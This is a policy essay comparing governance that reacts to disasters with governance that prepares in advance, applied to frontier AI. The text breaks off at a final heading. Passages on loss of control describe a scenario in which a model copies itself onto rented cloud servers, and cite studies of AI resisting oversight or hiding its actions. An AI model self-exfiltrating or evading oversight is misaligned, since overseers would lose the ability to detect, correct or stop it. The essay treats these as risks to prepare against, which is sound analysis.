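# Reactive and preparedness-based governance of fast-onset technological catastrophes

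## What it means to govern by reaction or by preparation

Governments protect people from disasters by making rules and by keeping services ready for emergencies. They can do this after a disaster has shown what was missing, or before one happens. Every government does some of both. The right balance depends on the hazard, especially on how much harm a first disaster would do and how soon that harm would become permanent. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the question because some fear an accident that would leave no time to learn from it.

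In April 2026 the American magazine The Progressive ran a column by Juhyun Nam, syndicated as *An AI threat looms, and we are not prepared*, that argued against relying on a "reactive model of governance" for AI. Nam wrote that oil spills and building collapses are plain to see, whereas an AI catastrophe "might not announce itself" until it is too late. Nam studies economics and computer science at Duke University, has interviewed AI safety researchers, and co-founded a platform that scores US senators on AI policy. The column is commentary and offers no evidence about how governments have dealt with spills or collapses, so its contrast still needs to be tested against the record. Visible disasters may not lead to good rules, and AI harms may give more warning than Nam expects.

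### The terms

Reactive governance means making rules and building capacity after a harm has occurred and people have recognised it. The alternative is to act beforehand, through prevention and preparedness. Prevention means trying to make a harmful event less likely. Preparedness is the authority, plans, people and equipment that a government puts in place so that it can detect and contain an event if prevention fails. Response is what people do during the event to stop it or limit the damage, and recovery is restoring what it destroyed.

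The way a town deals with fire illustrates all of these. Regulations on wiring and fuel storage are prevention. Keeping a fire brigade is preparedness, because its crews, engines and legal right to break down doors are in place before a fire starts. Putting out a fire is response, and rebuilding the house is recovery. A council that writes its wiring rules only after a street has burned down is governing reactively.

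The wiring rules in this last case are still a way to prevent the next fire. A rule can be both reactive and preventive, because "reactive" describes when a government acted and "preventive" describes what its measure does. Reactive and preparedness-based governance differ in whether a disaster has to happen before the measure exists.

These meanings stay close to the vocabulary that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in February 2017, except that the UN reserves "prevention" for the aim of avoiding harm completely, as with embankments that eliminate a flood risk or a ban on building in a danger zone. It uses "mitigation" for lessening the damage and "residual risk" for the danger that remains after every precaution, which is why a town with excellent wiring rules still pays for a fire brigade.

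The UN's disaster office, UNDRR, sets a fairly high standard for preparedness. Its *Preparedness* (2017) lists contingency plans, stockpiles, arrangements for evacuation and public information, training and field exercises, and requires institutions, law and budgets to support them, so a plan without money or legal power falls short. Response depends on all this, as UNDRR's *Response* (2017) points out, and has no sharp boundary with recovery. Temporary housing, for example, belongs to both.

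Writers on AI use "prevention" and "preparedness" more loosely. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) counts efforts to "predict, detect, or prevent" emergencies as preparedness. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) goes further and uses "emergency preparedness" for measures that make a catastrophe less likely, which is prevention. China's Emergency Response Law, as described in the same paper, also treats "prevention and preparedness" as a single phase, before monitoring, rescue and reconstruction.

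The looseness can hide a gap, because a country may have a good deal of prevention and almost no preparedness. Nam's complaint about American AI policy is partly about this gap. In the column, Nam asks for legal authority to shut down a dangerous system and for legislation drafted ahead of a crisis. Neither would do much to make a catastrophe less likely, but both are meant for use when prevention has failed.

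### Speed and visibility

Nam's contrast conflates two properties, and a harm can have either without the other. Fast-onset harm becomes irreversible within hours, days or a few weeks of starting. Unannounced harm is under way before anyone who could act knows about it.

Official terminology also blurs the difference between speed and surprise. UNDRR's *Disaster* defines a sudden-onset disaster as one triggered by an event that emerges "quickly or unexpectedly". But a flood can arrive quickly after forecasters have seen it coming for a week, and inspectors can be surprised to find a leak that began ten years earlier. The same entry lists epidemic disease as slow-onset, beside drought and sea-level rise. This classification is reasonable if the concern is how long an epidemic takes to disrupt a whole society, but much less so if it is how long health officials have to contain the first cluster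 of cases.

Keeping the properties apart gives four kinds of case.

| | Visible from the start | Hidden at first |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A tanker runs aground | An infection spreads before symptoms appear |
| **Slow** | A coastline erodes | A chemical seeps into groundwater |

These are illustrations, and different details could put any of them in another cell. For example, a tanker that leaks unseen at night is a hidden case for some hours.

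In an ordinary grounding, the crew knows at once that something is wrong and where the oil is coming from, and the ship and its owner can be identified. The building collapse in Nam's sentence is just as visible but far quicker, since the structure may come down in seconds, and no response can then undo the fall. Visibility alone does not provide time to respond, but it does let the public know what happened, which is useful for the next building.

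An infection that spreads between people who feel well is harder to contain. By the time patients reach a hospital, they may already have infected others whom nobody is monitoring. The British government kept an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register, a ranked list of threats, from 2008 to 2020. But its preparations did not anticipate the symptomless transmission of Covid-19, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*.

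Slow harms give governments more time to respond than fast ones do, but even visible slow harms can go unanswered. UNDRR's *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters* reports that governments often ignore such hazards while the effects build up, sometimes irreversibly, until they face an emergency. Better sensors would not solve this problem, because the obstacle is deciding to act.

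Groundwater contamination also poses the problem of not knowing when the harm began. UNDRR says that slow-onset events generally have no clear start or end, which makes their effects hard to assess. If a town discovers a chemical in its wells decades after the leak, the factory may have closed and several other firms may have used the site. Finding the source is then a separate task from discovering the harm, and either can take years.

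Some disaster researchers object to sorting disasters by speed. They argue that every disaster develops slowly from existing weaknesses, and that only the hazard that exposes them can be sudden. This seems right about causes, and it is a good argument for prevention. But once a hazard has arrived, officials still need to know how many hours they have left to act.

### The time test

Whether reaction can be enough in a particular event comes down to a sum. Somebody has to notice the harm, and the time this takes is the detection lag. Somebody has to establish what or who is causing it, which takes the attribution lag. A person with authority then has to decide what to do, and others have to do it. Reaction suffices only if

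*detection + attribution + decision + action < time until the harm becomes irreversible*

Fire engineers use a test of the same form when they design buildings. Cooper and Stroup's *Calculating Available Safe Egress Time (ASET)* describes a computer program that estimates how long the occupants of a burning room have to get out. The estimate depends on when the fire is detected and when conditions become hazardous, so a late alarm leaves less time to escape. Building Design+Construction's *How performance-based egress solutions help maintain the integrity of building designs* divides the time occupants need into the time to realise there is a fire, the time to start moving, and the time to get out. The British standards body BSI adds that the time available should exceed the time required by a margin of safety, because fires differ and predictions are uncertain.

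The engineers' calculation leaves out attribution because people can leave a burning building without knowing what started the fire. In other emergencies, attribution matters to the extent that the remedy depends on the cause. Officials have to identify a faulty computer system before they can shut it down, for example, though they can close a polluted beach without knowing whose oil is on it.

Some invented numbers show how the test works. Suppose that a harm becomes irreversible 48 hours after it starts.

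| Invented case (hours) | Detection | Attribution | Decision | Action | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed quickly | 1 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 28 hours to spare |
| Hidden for three days | 72 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 91 | 43 hours too late |
| Hidden, with a faster response | 72 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 76 | 28 hours too late |

In the third case, the government has cut its decision time from six hours to one and its action time from twelve hours to two. The faster response does not change the outcome, because the deadline passed a full day before anyone knew there was a problem.

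Faster response is still worth the money if the detection lag is likely to fall between 29 and 44 hours. With the slower response, attribution, decision and action take 19 hours, so somebody has to discover the harm in under 29 hours. With the faster response, they take 4 hours, so discovery can take almost 44. If discovery takes more than 48 hours, only earlier detection or prevention would help.

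The test is cruder than it looks. Harm rarely becomes irreversible all at once. In an oil spill, for example, a crew that arrives too late to protect the first two beaches may still save the third. The stages can also overlap, as when a port authority closes a harbour while investigators are still looking for the source of a leak. Even a response that finishes in time may not work, so the sum gives only a necessary condition for reaction to succeed, and it assumes that each stage starts after the previous one ends.

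A government with no plan may spend months of its decision time passing a law and months of its action time hiring and training people. Preparedness means doing that work before an event begins. Monitoring shortens detection time. The United Nations describes early warning as a chain that runs from knowledge of the risk through detection and official warnings to readiness to respond, and notes that a failure in one part could make the whole chain fail. Prevention makes the event itself less likely.

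Rules that a government writes after a disaster come too late to prevent it, so the case for reactive governance depends on society being able to bear the first loss and do better the next time. A government may therefore reasonably wait to learn from an event such as a building collapse, even though it happens too fast for new rules to limit the harm, but not from one so harmful that it leaves no second chance.

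### Frontier AI and loss of control

An AI model is a computer program, usually one that has learned from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses "frontier AI" to mean the most capable models and the systems that developers build on them. Many of those systems are AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as a system that makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on the web or delegating work to other agents. An agent may therefore do a great deal before anyone reviews its work.

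Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside its operator's instructions and cannot readily be stopped. Published definitions differ on how much control must be lost. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, require that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the existing definitions, found no usable agreement among them, and proposed a scale instead. The scale begins with deviation, followed by a "bounded" loss that is severe but that people can still interrupt, and then a "strict" loss that is severe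 and hard to interrupt. Under the time test, a bounded loss still leaves people time to intervene.

AI catastrophes need not all fall in the same cell of the table. Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer oversee them. This would probably be slow and at least partly visible, more like erosion than infection. An attack by a person using AI as a weapon may involve no loss of control.

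Nam has the fast and hidden case in mind, and the evidence for it is limited. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 empirical studies of systems available up to mid-2025, concentrating on AI that actively resists human oversight. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. They also warn that the most severe incidents may not be "detectable, attributable, or recoverable from", criteria close to those of the time test.

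Mengesha and colleagues address the same worry with a planning exercise in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect this, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. A government can estimate how many hours each step would take without first agreeing on how likely such an escape is.

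## The case for acting after harm has been shown

A government that plans for an escaped AI model spends money and attention on something that may never happen, and more familiar dangers compete for both. Wildavsky and Weiner observed in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that most public decisions are instead reactions to what has already happened. Several bodies of work in the study of risk, the economics of accidents and the politics of legislation treat this habit as reasonable, or at least hard to avoid, though their arguments do not all depend on the same assumptions about a hazard.

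### Trial and error

The fullest defence of learning from harm is Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988). Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, contrasted anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear, and to learn from them. In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, Wildavsky gives a ban on certain drugs as an example of anticipation. The resilient counterpart is an inventive drug industry that can produce new medicines when new diseases arrive.

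The argument starts from what a regulator would have to know to prevent a harm: what will go wrong, how likely it is, and which remedy would work without making things worse. In their encyclopaedia article *Risk and Safety*, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky call these demands "large, often impossibly so". Using a technology reveals faults that nobody thought to look for, and the damage is small if the early trials are small.

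Wildavsky called the opposite policy "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new until they can guarantee that it will do no harm. He attacked it in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He argued that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Proving that no harm will occur is very expensive because it means ruling out one hypothetical danger after another. Trying fewer new things also carries risks, because existing dangers go uncorrected.

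The other half of the argument is that resilience draws on wealth, knowledge, communications and organisation, which are useful against many kinds of trouble. A society that spends them on a long list of particular threats has less left for one that was not on the list. Wildavsky therefore regarded economic growth as a safety measure. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate by Peter Huber that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk for a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. The estimate needs some caution because good health also makes it easier to earn more, so a correlation between income and health does not show how much safety an extra dollar buys.

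*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), a review of the book by the sociologist James Short, reports that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where officials can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. If either kind of knowledge is poor, he favoured more resilience and less anticipation. But he never proposed relying on resilience alone. The 1979 letter concedes that this would overload a society's capacity to respond, and suggests guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils. Wildavsky and Weiner had already accepted that where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Wildavsky's case for resilience therefore does not extend to waiting for an unrecoverable disaster.

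The case for acting after harm also depends on how the system is structured. Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" holds that the whole stays safe because its parts take risks, as when some firms in a market fail and others learn from them. Short points out that this works only if the failures are independent, and that large systems with closely linked parts are prone to accidents that spread. Suppose a hundred hospitals each use different software to check prescriptions. If one program has a dangerous fault, the other ninety-nine hospitals can learn from it. But if they all rely on the same AI model, a fault in it may reach every hospital on the same day. Wildavsky's own advice on energy is consistent with Short's point, since he wanted a variety of sources and said he would limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry.

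Short makes two further objections. Wildavsky counts benefits and harms in total, so he says little about whether the people harmed by the errors are the ones who gain from the trials. He also infers from falling death rates that new technology has brought more safety than danger, although some of the improvement came from scientists finding hazards and from governments monitoring public health in anticipation of trouble.

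Resilience in Wildavsky's sense overlaps with preparedness, because communications and capable organisations must exist before an emergency to be useful during it. He objected mainly to efforts to prevent hypothetical hazards. He would presumably have been more suspicious of a detailed plan for one imagined AI disaster than of a well-equipped emergency service.

### Liability after harm, regulation before it

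Wildavsky's account leaves open who should pay for the errors. Under accident law, the injurer often does. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (*Journal of Legal Studies*, 1984). Courts act after a harm, but companies know beforehand that they may have to pay, so liability can also prevent harm.

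Shavell's later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), gives the reasoning in its simplest form. Let *x* be the amount a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society wants to make the total expected cost as small as possible:

*x + p(x)h*

Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. Its expected cost then equals society's, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court sets the right standard, the company will meet it, because meeting it costs less than falling short and paying damages.

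Negligence and strict liability differ in how they affect the amount of risky activity. A company that has met the negligence standard does not pay for the accidents that still occur, so it tends to do too much of the activity. For instance, a court might consider how carefully a developer tested an AI agent but not how many copies it deployed. Strict liability makes the developer consider both.

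Shavell names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is preferable, one of which is whether the government or the private party knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is an advantage if the company is better informed. A frontier AI developer usually knows more than the government because it holds the training records, test results and usage logs, while officials see only what it discloses voluntarily or is legally required to hand over. This favours liability, but the developer may still know little about the risk, and if it cannot predict how its model will behave, it cannot calculate how much care to take. In negligence cases, a court also has to decide what precautions were reasonable in an industry that keeps changing its methods. Strict liability avoids this problem because the court has to establish only the harm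 and who caused it.

As the possible harm grows, the case for liability weakens mainly because the company responsible may be unable to pay. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent accidents that would cost more than that. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It prevents an expected $50 million of harm a year, so it is worth buying. But a developer with $2 billion of assets would save only $10 million a year in expected damages, so it would be better off financially without the safeguard. The developer would need more than $4 billion at stake for the safeguard to pay for itself.

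The largest AI developers could pay for a good deal of ordinary harm, but none could pay for harm on the scale of a severe pandemic. Shavell discusses several remedies, and each has a drawback here. Compulsory insurance works well if insurers can observe a company's precautions and charge accordingly, but if they cannot, it may make the company less careful. Another remedy is a tax equal to the expected harm. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 cannot pay for a $1 million accident, but it can pay a $10,000 tax on a 1 per cent chance of one. To set such a tax on frontier AI, a government would need an agreed probability of catastrophe, and advocates of reaction hope to avoid having to estimate such probabilities in advance.

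A company that can pay may still not be sued. Victims often know best who hurt them and how badly, which is a reason to let them sue. But Shavell notes that people exposed to an odourless, invisible carcinogen may be unaware of any harm. Similarly, a person who loses a job offer or a bank password may never learn that an AI system was involved. Even a victim who knows may have to choose whether to sue the company that trained the model, the one that built a product on it or the user who gave the instruction. The attribution lag can therefore also weaken a company's incentive to take care.

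Liability is generally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts examine conduct only after someone has been harmed, while inspectors have to check companies whether or not anything has gone wrong. Shavell argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that this saving is intrinsic to the negligence rule. The saving matters less for frontier AI than for driving or shopkeeping, because only a few companies train the most capable models and a regulator could watch them all. The expense would be in hiring people who understand what they are inspecting.

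Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally advantageous. Shavell also thought that the state should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. For frontier AI, the four determinants seem to favour liability for common and traceable harms, and some regulation in advance for very large or hidden ones.

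Wildavsky would have accepted only part of this. He complained that American courts had moved from negligence towards strict liability, turning accident law into another form of anticipation. He thought fear of lawsuits was leading companies to withhold useful products and doctors to order unnecessary tests. Short replies that the older law had been callous to victims, and that accident law had done little to deter companies from causing injuries that take years to appear. The disagreement bears on AI because strict liability is the form of liability that requires the least of courts, but Wildavsky thought it the most likely to discourage trial and error.

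### The dilemma of control

People who think only about single accidents can easily miss that waiting makes a technology harder to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they do not know enough about its effects to say which changes are needed. By the time the effects are clear, factories, habits and livelihoods depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

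The example shows that early rules can address the wrong harms. A government that had regulated cars to control dust would have done nothing about traffic deaths or exhaust fumes. Defenders of reactive governance can fairly say that AI regulators face the same risk, and that rules written for one generation of models may not suit the next.

But the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, that established technologies are hard to change, counts against waiting. By the time the car's real problems were plain, whole cities had grown up around it. Collingridge advised people who must decide in ignorance to choose options they can reverse and watch for signs of a mistake, rather than wait for certainty. For AI, this would mean considering which steps are hard to undo. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one whose files it has published for anyone to download.

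### Disasters and majorities

A good safety rule may fail to pass because it imposes costs on identifiable companies now, while the people it would save will never know that it saved them. The companies have good reason to lobby against the rule, and the future beneficiaries are not organised to lobby for it. A disaster can change this balance because its victims are visible to everyone.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon gave a widely used account of how this happens. He argued that the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists work on, and the political mood develop largely separately. Now and then they come together, and a "policy window" opens in which a law can pass. A crisis or a change of government can open one. Windows close quickly, so the people who succeed usually have a proposal ready.

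Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare and visibly harmful. The public and policymakers learn of such an event at almost the same time, which makes it hard for an industry to keep the problem quiet. The Oil Pollution Act, which the US Congress passed in 1990 after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill, is a standard example of a law that followed such an event.

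Kingdon and Birkland's work on how laws get made supports a practical case for reaction, since advocates who push for strict rules before the public sees a problem may get a weak law or none. Their work does not show that laws made after disasters are good ones. There is also a democratic argument, because people may reasonably want to see evidence of harm before they accept limits on what they can build or use.

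Yet both theories give preparation a large role. If a window stays open for only a few months, somebody must draft the proposal before it opens, which is what Nam meant by legislation ready on the shelf. Birkland also found that disasters had more effect where an organised community of specialists was ready to use them, which was true of earthquakes but hardly of hurricanes. A harm can become a focusing event only once somebody reveals it.

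A warning may sometimes be enough to prompt officials to act. An article in Resources, a magazine about environmental and energy policy, describes Anthropic's 2026 announcement about the abilities of its Mythos model as a "warning shot" and mentions reports that the White House might begin reviewing new models before their release. If those reports are right, a demonstration of a model's abilities has led officials who had shown little interest in forecasts to consider acting. The article also argues that such reviews are a poor substitute for legislation.

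### Who argues this way about AI

American federal policy in 2026 leans towards fewer advance restrictions. On 20 March the Trump administration published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which makes recommendations to Congress in seven areas. The administration wants to encourage innovation, promote American dominance in AI and override certain state laws (Mayer Brown, *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework*, 2026). The framework creates no legal obligations (ZwillGen, *White House AI Policy Framework*, 2026), so its effect depends on what Congress does with it.

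According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the administration wants to reduce friction between competing state rules and promote innovation. These are reasons for uniform and light regulation, not a theory of learning by error. The administration also asks for some safeguards, including age checks, parental controls and features to reduce the risk of self-harm among children. Even these proposals follow visible harm, since families had already sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who used their chatbots.

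A government that gives up advance rules relies more on the courts, and the American position on liability is unsettled. Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft bill two days before the framework, and the law firm Alston & Bird lists liability for AI developers among the notable differences between the two. The wording of any federal override also matters a great deal, because American accident law is mostly state law. If Congress overrode state safety rules and also barred negligence suits under state law, it would weaken prevention and remove much of the remedy available after harm.

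Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, takes up Wildavsky's argument in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He concludes that people should generally be free to try new technologies unless someone can show that the technologies would cause serious harm. Thierer has applied this to AI by calling for a moratorium on new state AI laws, which he describes as a "learning period". The term implies that the federal government should learn something during the moratorium, which would require collecting information about what goes wrong.

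*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to spread over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods and are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, society will have many chances to notice failures and correct them. They reject policies that would confine powerful models to a few companies, partly because these create single points of failure.

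But the essay offers little support for government inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor's main approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, for which they recommend early warning systems, adverse event reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Most of these are preparedness measures. They oppose advance restrictions much more than they oppose preparation, and they agree with much of what Nam recommends on preparation. Nam also wants a legal power to shut down AI systems, which is probably harder to reconcile with their view, depending on how widely officials could use it.

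### When reaction can work

Taken together, these arguments assume that a harm has five properties.

| Condition | Why reaction needs it |
|---|---|
| Visible | People cannot learn from, sue over or legislate against a harm that they have not noticed |
| Bounded | The damage must leave most of society intact and able to adapt |
| Attributable | A court needs a defendant, and a rule-maker needs a cause |
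| Compensable | A company that cannot pay has too little reason to take care |
| Survivable | A lesson is useful only to people who are still able to apply it |

Liability needs all five conditions. Trial and error can do without compensation, as long as somebody works out what went wrong. Disaster politics needs even less, since legislators can act on a rough idea of the cause without knowing which company was at fault. They may therefore pass a good law in response to a harm that the courts could not deal with.

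Many AI harms meet every condition. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The passenger knew what he had lost and whose chatbot had misled him, and the airline could easily pay. Requiring a licence for such chatbots in advance would probably have cost more than it saved.

Writers disagree about the severe cases. Harm may go unnoticed when an AI system, or a person using one, has reason to hide what it is doing, so Uuk and colleagues' warning about incidents that nobody can detect or attribute applies here. Better records would help with detection and attribution, but only if they survive and somebody reads them. How far harm spreads depends on how many services rely on the same few models and how fast a fault can travel between them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cautious adoption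 to keep failures local, which is less reassuring to anyone who expects companies to hand important work to agents quickly.

No company could pay compensation for a large enough harm, so the dispute is over how likely such harm is. Whether a society could survive the harm is even more difficult to settle by experience, because a society that did not survive could not learn from it. Advocates of reaction can answer that smaller accidents will come first and show what is needed. A reactive policy for severe AI risks depends on this claim, which may well be true.

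## The case for preparing before harm occurs

People who want governments to prepare in advance argue that prevention will sometimes fail, that some failures leave no time to improvise, and that nobody can build the capacity to respond during the event. They worry about the first large accident because officials will have to deal with it using whatever authority, staff and equipment they already have. They can hold this view and still accept that small accidents may well come first and show what is needed.

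### The argument in steps

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that even prevention that works about 99 per cent of the time is unlikely to contain every failure in a complex system. If safeguards stop each of a hundred dangerous situations with 99 per cent reliability, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 per cent. Mengesha still regards prevention as the best investment against threats to human survival, but thinks additional effort may do more good elsewhere, because companies and governments have done so little to plan for what happens when prevention fails.

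The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows why organisations need to install software fixes and receive advice early. WannaCry was ransomware, malicious software that locks a computer's files until the owner pays. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London policy institute Chatham House, reports that WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier, but many organisations, including Britain's National Health Service, had not installed it. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice did not reach them early enough. The attack cost the health service £92 million.

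The same attack also counts against the last step. By the evening, an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying an internet address that the software tried to contact. This was improvised and partly lucky, but it shows that people sometimes build capacity during a crisis. A more defensible claim is that a government cannot rely on doing so, especially for things that take months to arrange, such as legal powers, trained staff and working relationships with companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new in 2017 but already in place when the attack came, and Wilkinson and colleagues credit its technical standing for its ability to coordinate the response.

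### Irreversible harm

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more generally in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that when a harm cannot be undone and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should be willing to pay something to keep their choices open until they know more. Economists call this buying an option.

Paying to keep an option open can be worthwhile, as a hypothetical example shows. If publishing a model's files today would bring $100 million in benefits, with a 5 per cent chance of also causing $1 billion of harm, the expected gain would be $50 million. If the developer instead spent a year on tests that would settle whether the model is dangerous, the delay would cost $10 million in lost benefits. The developer would then publish only in the 95 per cent of cases where the tests went well, for an expected gain of $85.5 million. Waiting is better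 because nobody can recall the files once they are published. If the developer could withdraw the model before it did any damage, publishing at once would be better.

Sunstein treated catastrophe as a separate reason for precaution. People tend to underrate very large, unlikely harms, and politicians tend to put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. In some cases nobody can assign a sensible probability to the worst outcome.

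Noam Kolt, also a legal scholar, made a similar case about AI in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). "Black swan" is the writer Nassim Taleb's term for an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt wants regulators to anticipate such events and to give worst cases more weight when they compare costs and benefits. Because regulators cannot know which rules will work, he also wants them to combine strategies that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, choose ones they can expand, and keep trying new ones. Kolt does not expect companies to make these preparations themselves, because they compete on what their systems can do and do not pay for most of the harm those systems might cause.

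Giving worst cases extra weight is open to Wildavsky's complaint about hypothetical dangers, because people can imagine a worst case for almost any technology and for many precautions. Sunstein's option partly addresses this because it favours measures that keep choices open over those that close them. A trained emergency team costs relatively little if the danger turns out to be imaginary, whereas a permanent ban on a useful model could deprive people of large benefits.

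### Preparing to prevent

Advocates of preparation disagree about what to prepare. Some want to settle safety measures early enough to prevent an emergency. Others want a government that can contain one, and a third group wants laws and treaties ready for the political opening that follows.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* compares AI emergencies to fires, and focuses more on prevention, the equivalent of fire-resistant building codes, than on fire escapes. It recommends that Chinese regulators require frontier AI developers to adopt policies built on what Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, called "if-then commitments". A developer promises that if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, then certain safeguards will be in place. For example, it might promise not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until the developer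 has shown that users cannot get round the model's refusals.

A commitment that takes effect only when a model reaches a certain capability is attractive because people can agree to it without agreeing on when, or whether, that will happen. Someone who thinks such a model is twenty years away loses little by promising to be careful with it. A framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025 works in a similar way, with "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can halt development or release.

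A company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. Eight of the twenty companies that agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had not done so. The researchers conclude that governments should put the commitments into law.

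Writing the commitments into law would make them harder to withdraw, but somebody would still have to check that companies kept them. Mengesha and colleagues note that the published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. A company's commitment also covers only what the company will do, not which officials would act if the safeguards failed or what they could do.

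### Preparing to respond

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues gave an early account of the government's role, which they divided into detection, escalation and response. Escalation means getting a warning to someone who understands it and has the authority to act, and it can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, a junior official might hear that a model has begun to speed up AI research dramatically but not know whom to tell, or might tell a superior who cannot see why this is a security matter. Wasil and colleagues thought the American government might have only days or weeks to respond, so they recommended a specialised office, staffed hotlines, written plans and regular drills.

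The paper is more cautious about response than its title suggests. In two of its three main scenarios, a thief steals a powerful model's files or the developer publishes them. Nobody can then "unrelease" the model, and the paper advises the government to put most of its effort into preventing those cases.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

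Mengesha worries that the organisations involved would not know what to expect of one another. A developer, a cloud company, a power company and a regulator might each have a sensible plan, but the plans might still conflict. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to expose such conflicts in advance. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and each organisation would file what it would do in them, under what conditions and with what resources. For example, a developer might assume in its filing that cloud companies will suspend a suspicious account within an hour, while the largest cloud company states in its own that it would wait for a court order. The registry's staff could point out this conflict years before an emergency.

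The full proposal includes rewards and penalties, such as access to public computing resources for good plans and a bond that a company forfeits if it fails to act as it said it would. Mengesha thinks a useful first version needs only scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the filings. But companies may file plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out, as has happened with oil spills, and officials may mistake a full registry for real readiness.

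Companies could share their plans now without any registry. Mengesha argues that they do not because coordination is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose five companies could each spend $3 million a year on joint exercises, and each contribution is worth $1 million to every one of the five. If all five take part, each spends $3 million and gets $5 million in benefits. But a company that drops out saves $3 million and loses only $1 million in benefits. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the work to the others, and the exercises may never happen. The companies also leave the benefit to the public out of this calculation.

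Companies also have reasons to stay vague. A published trigger limits what managers can do later and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty about the danger makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate negotiations in which players had to contribute enough money together to avert a shared disaster. When they did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes. A registry could reduce uncertainty about what other parties would do, though it would not remove uncertainty about the danger itself.

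### Planning without a forecast

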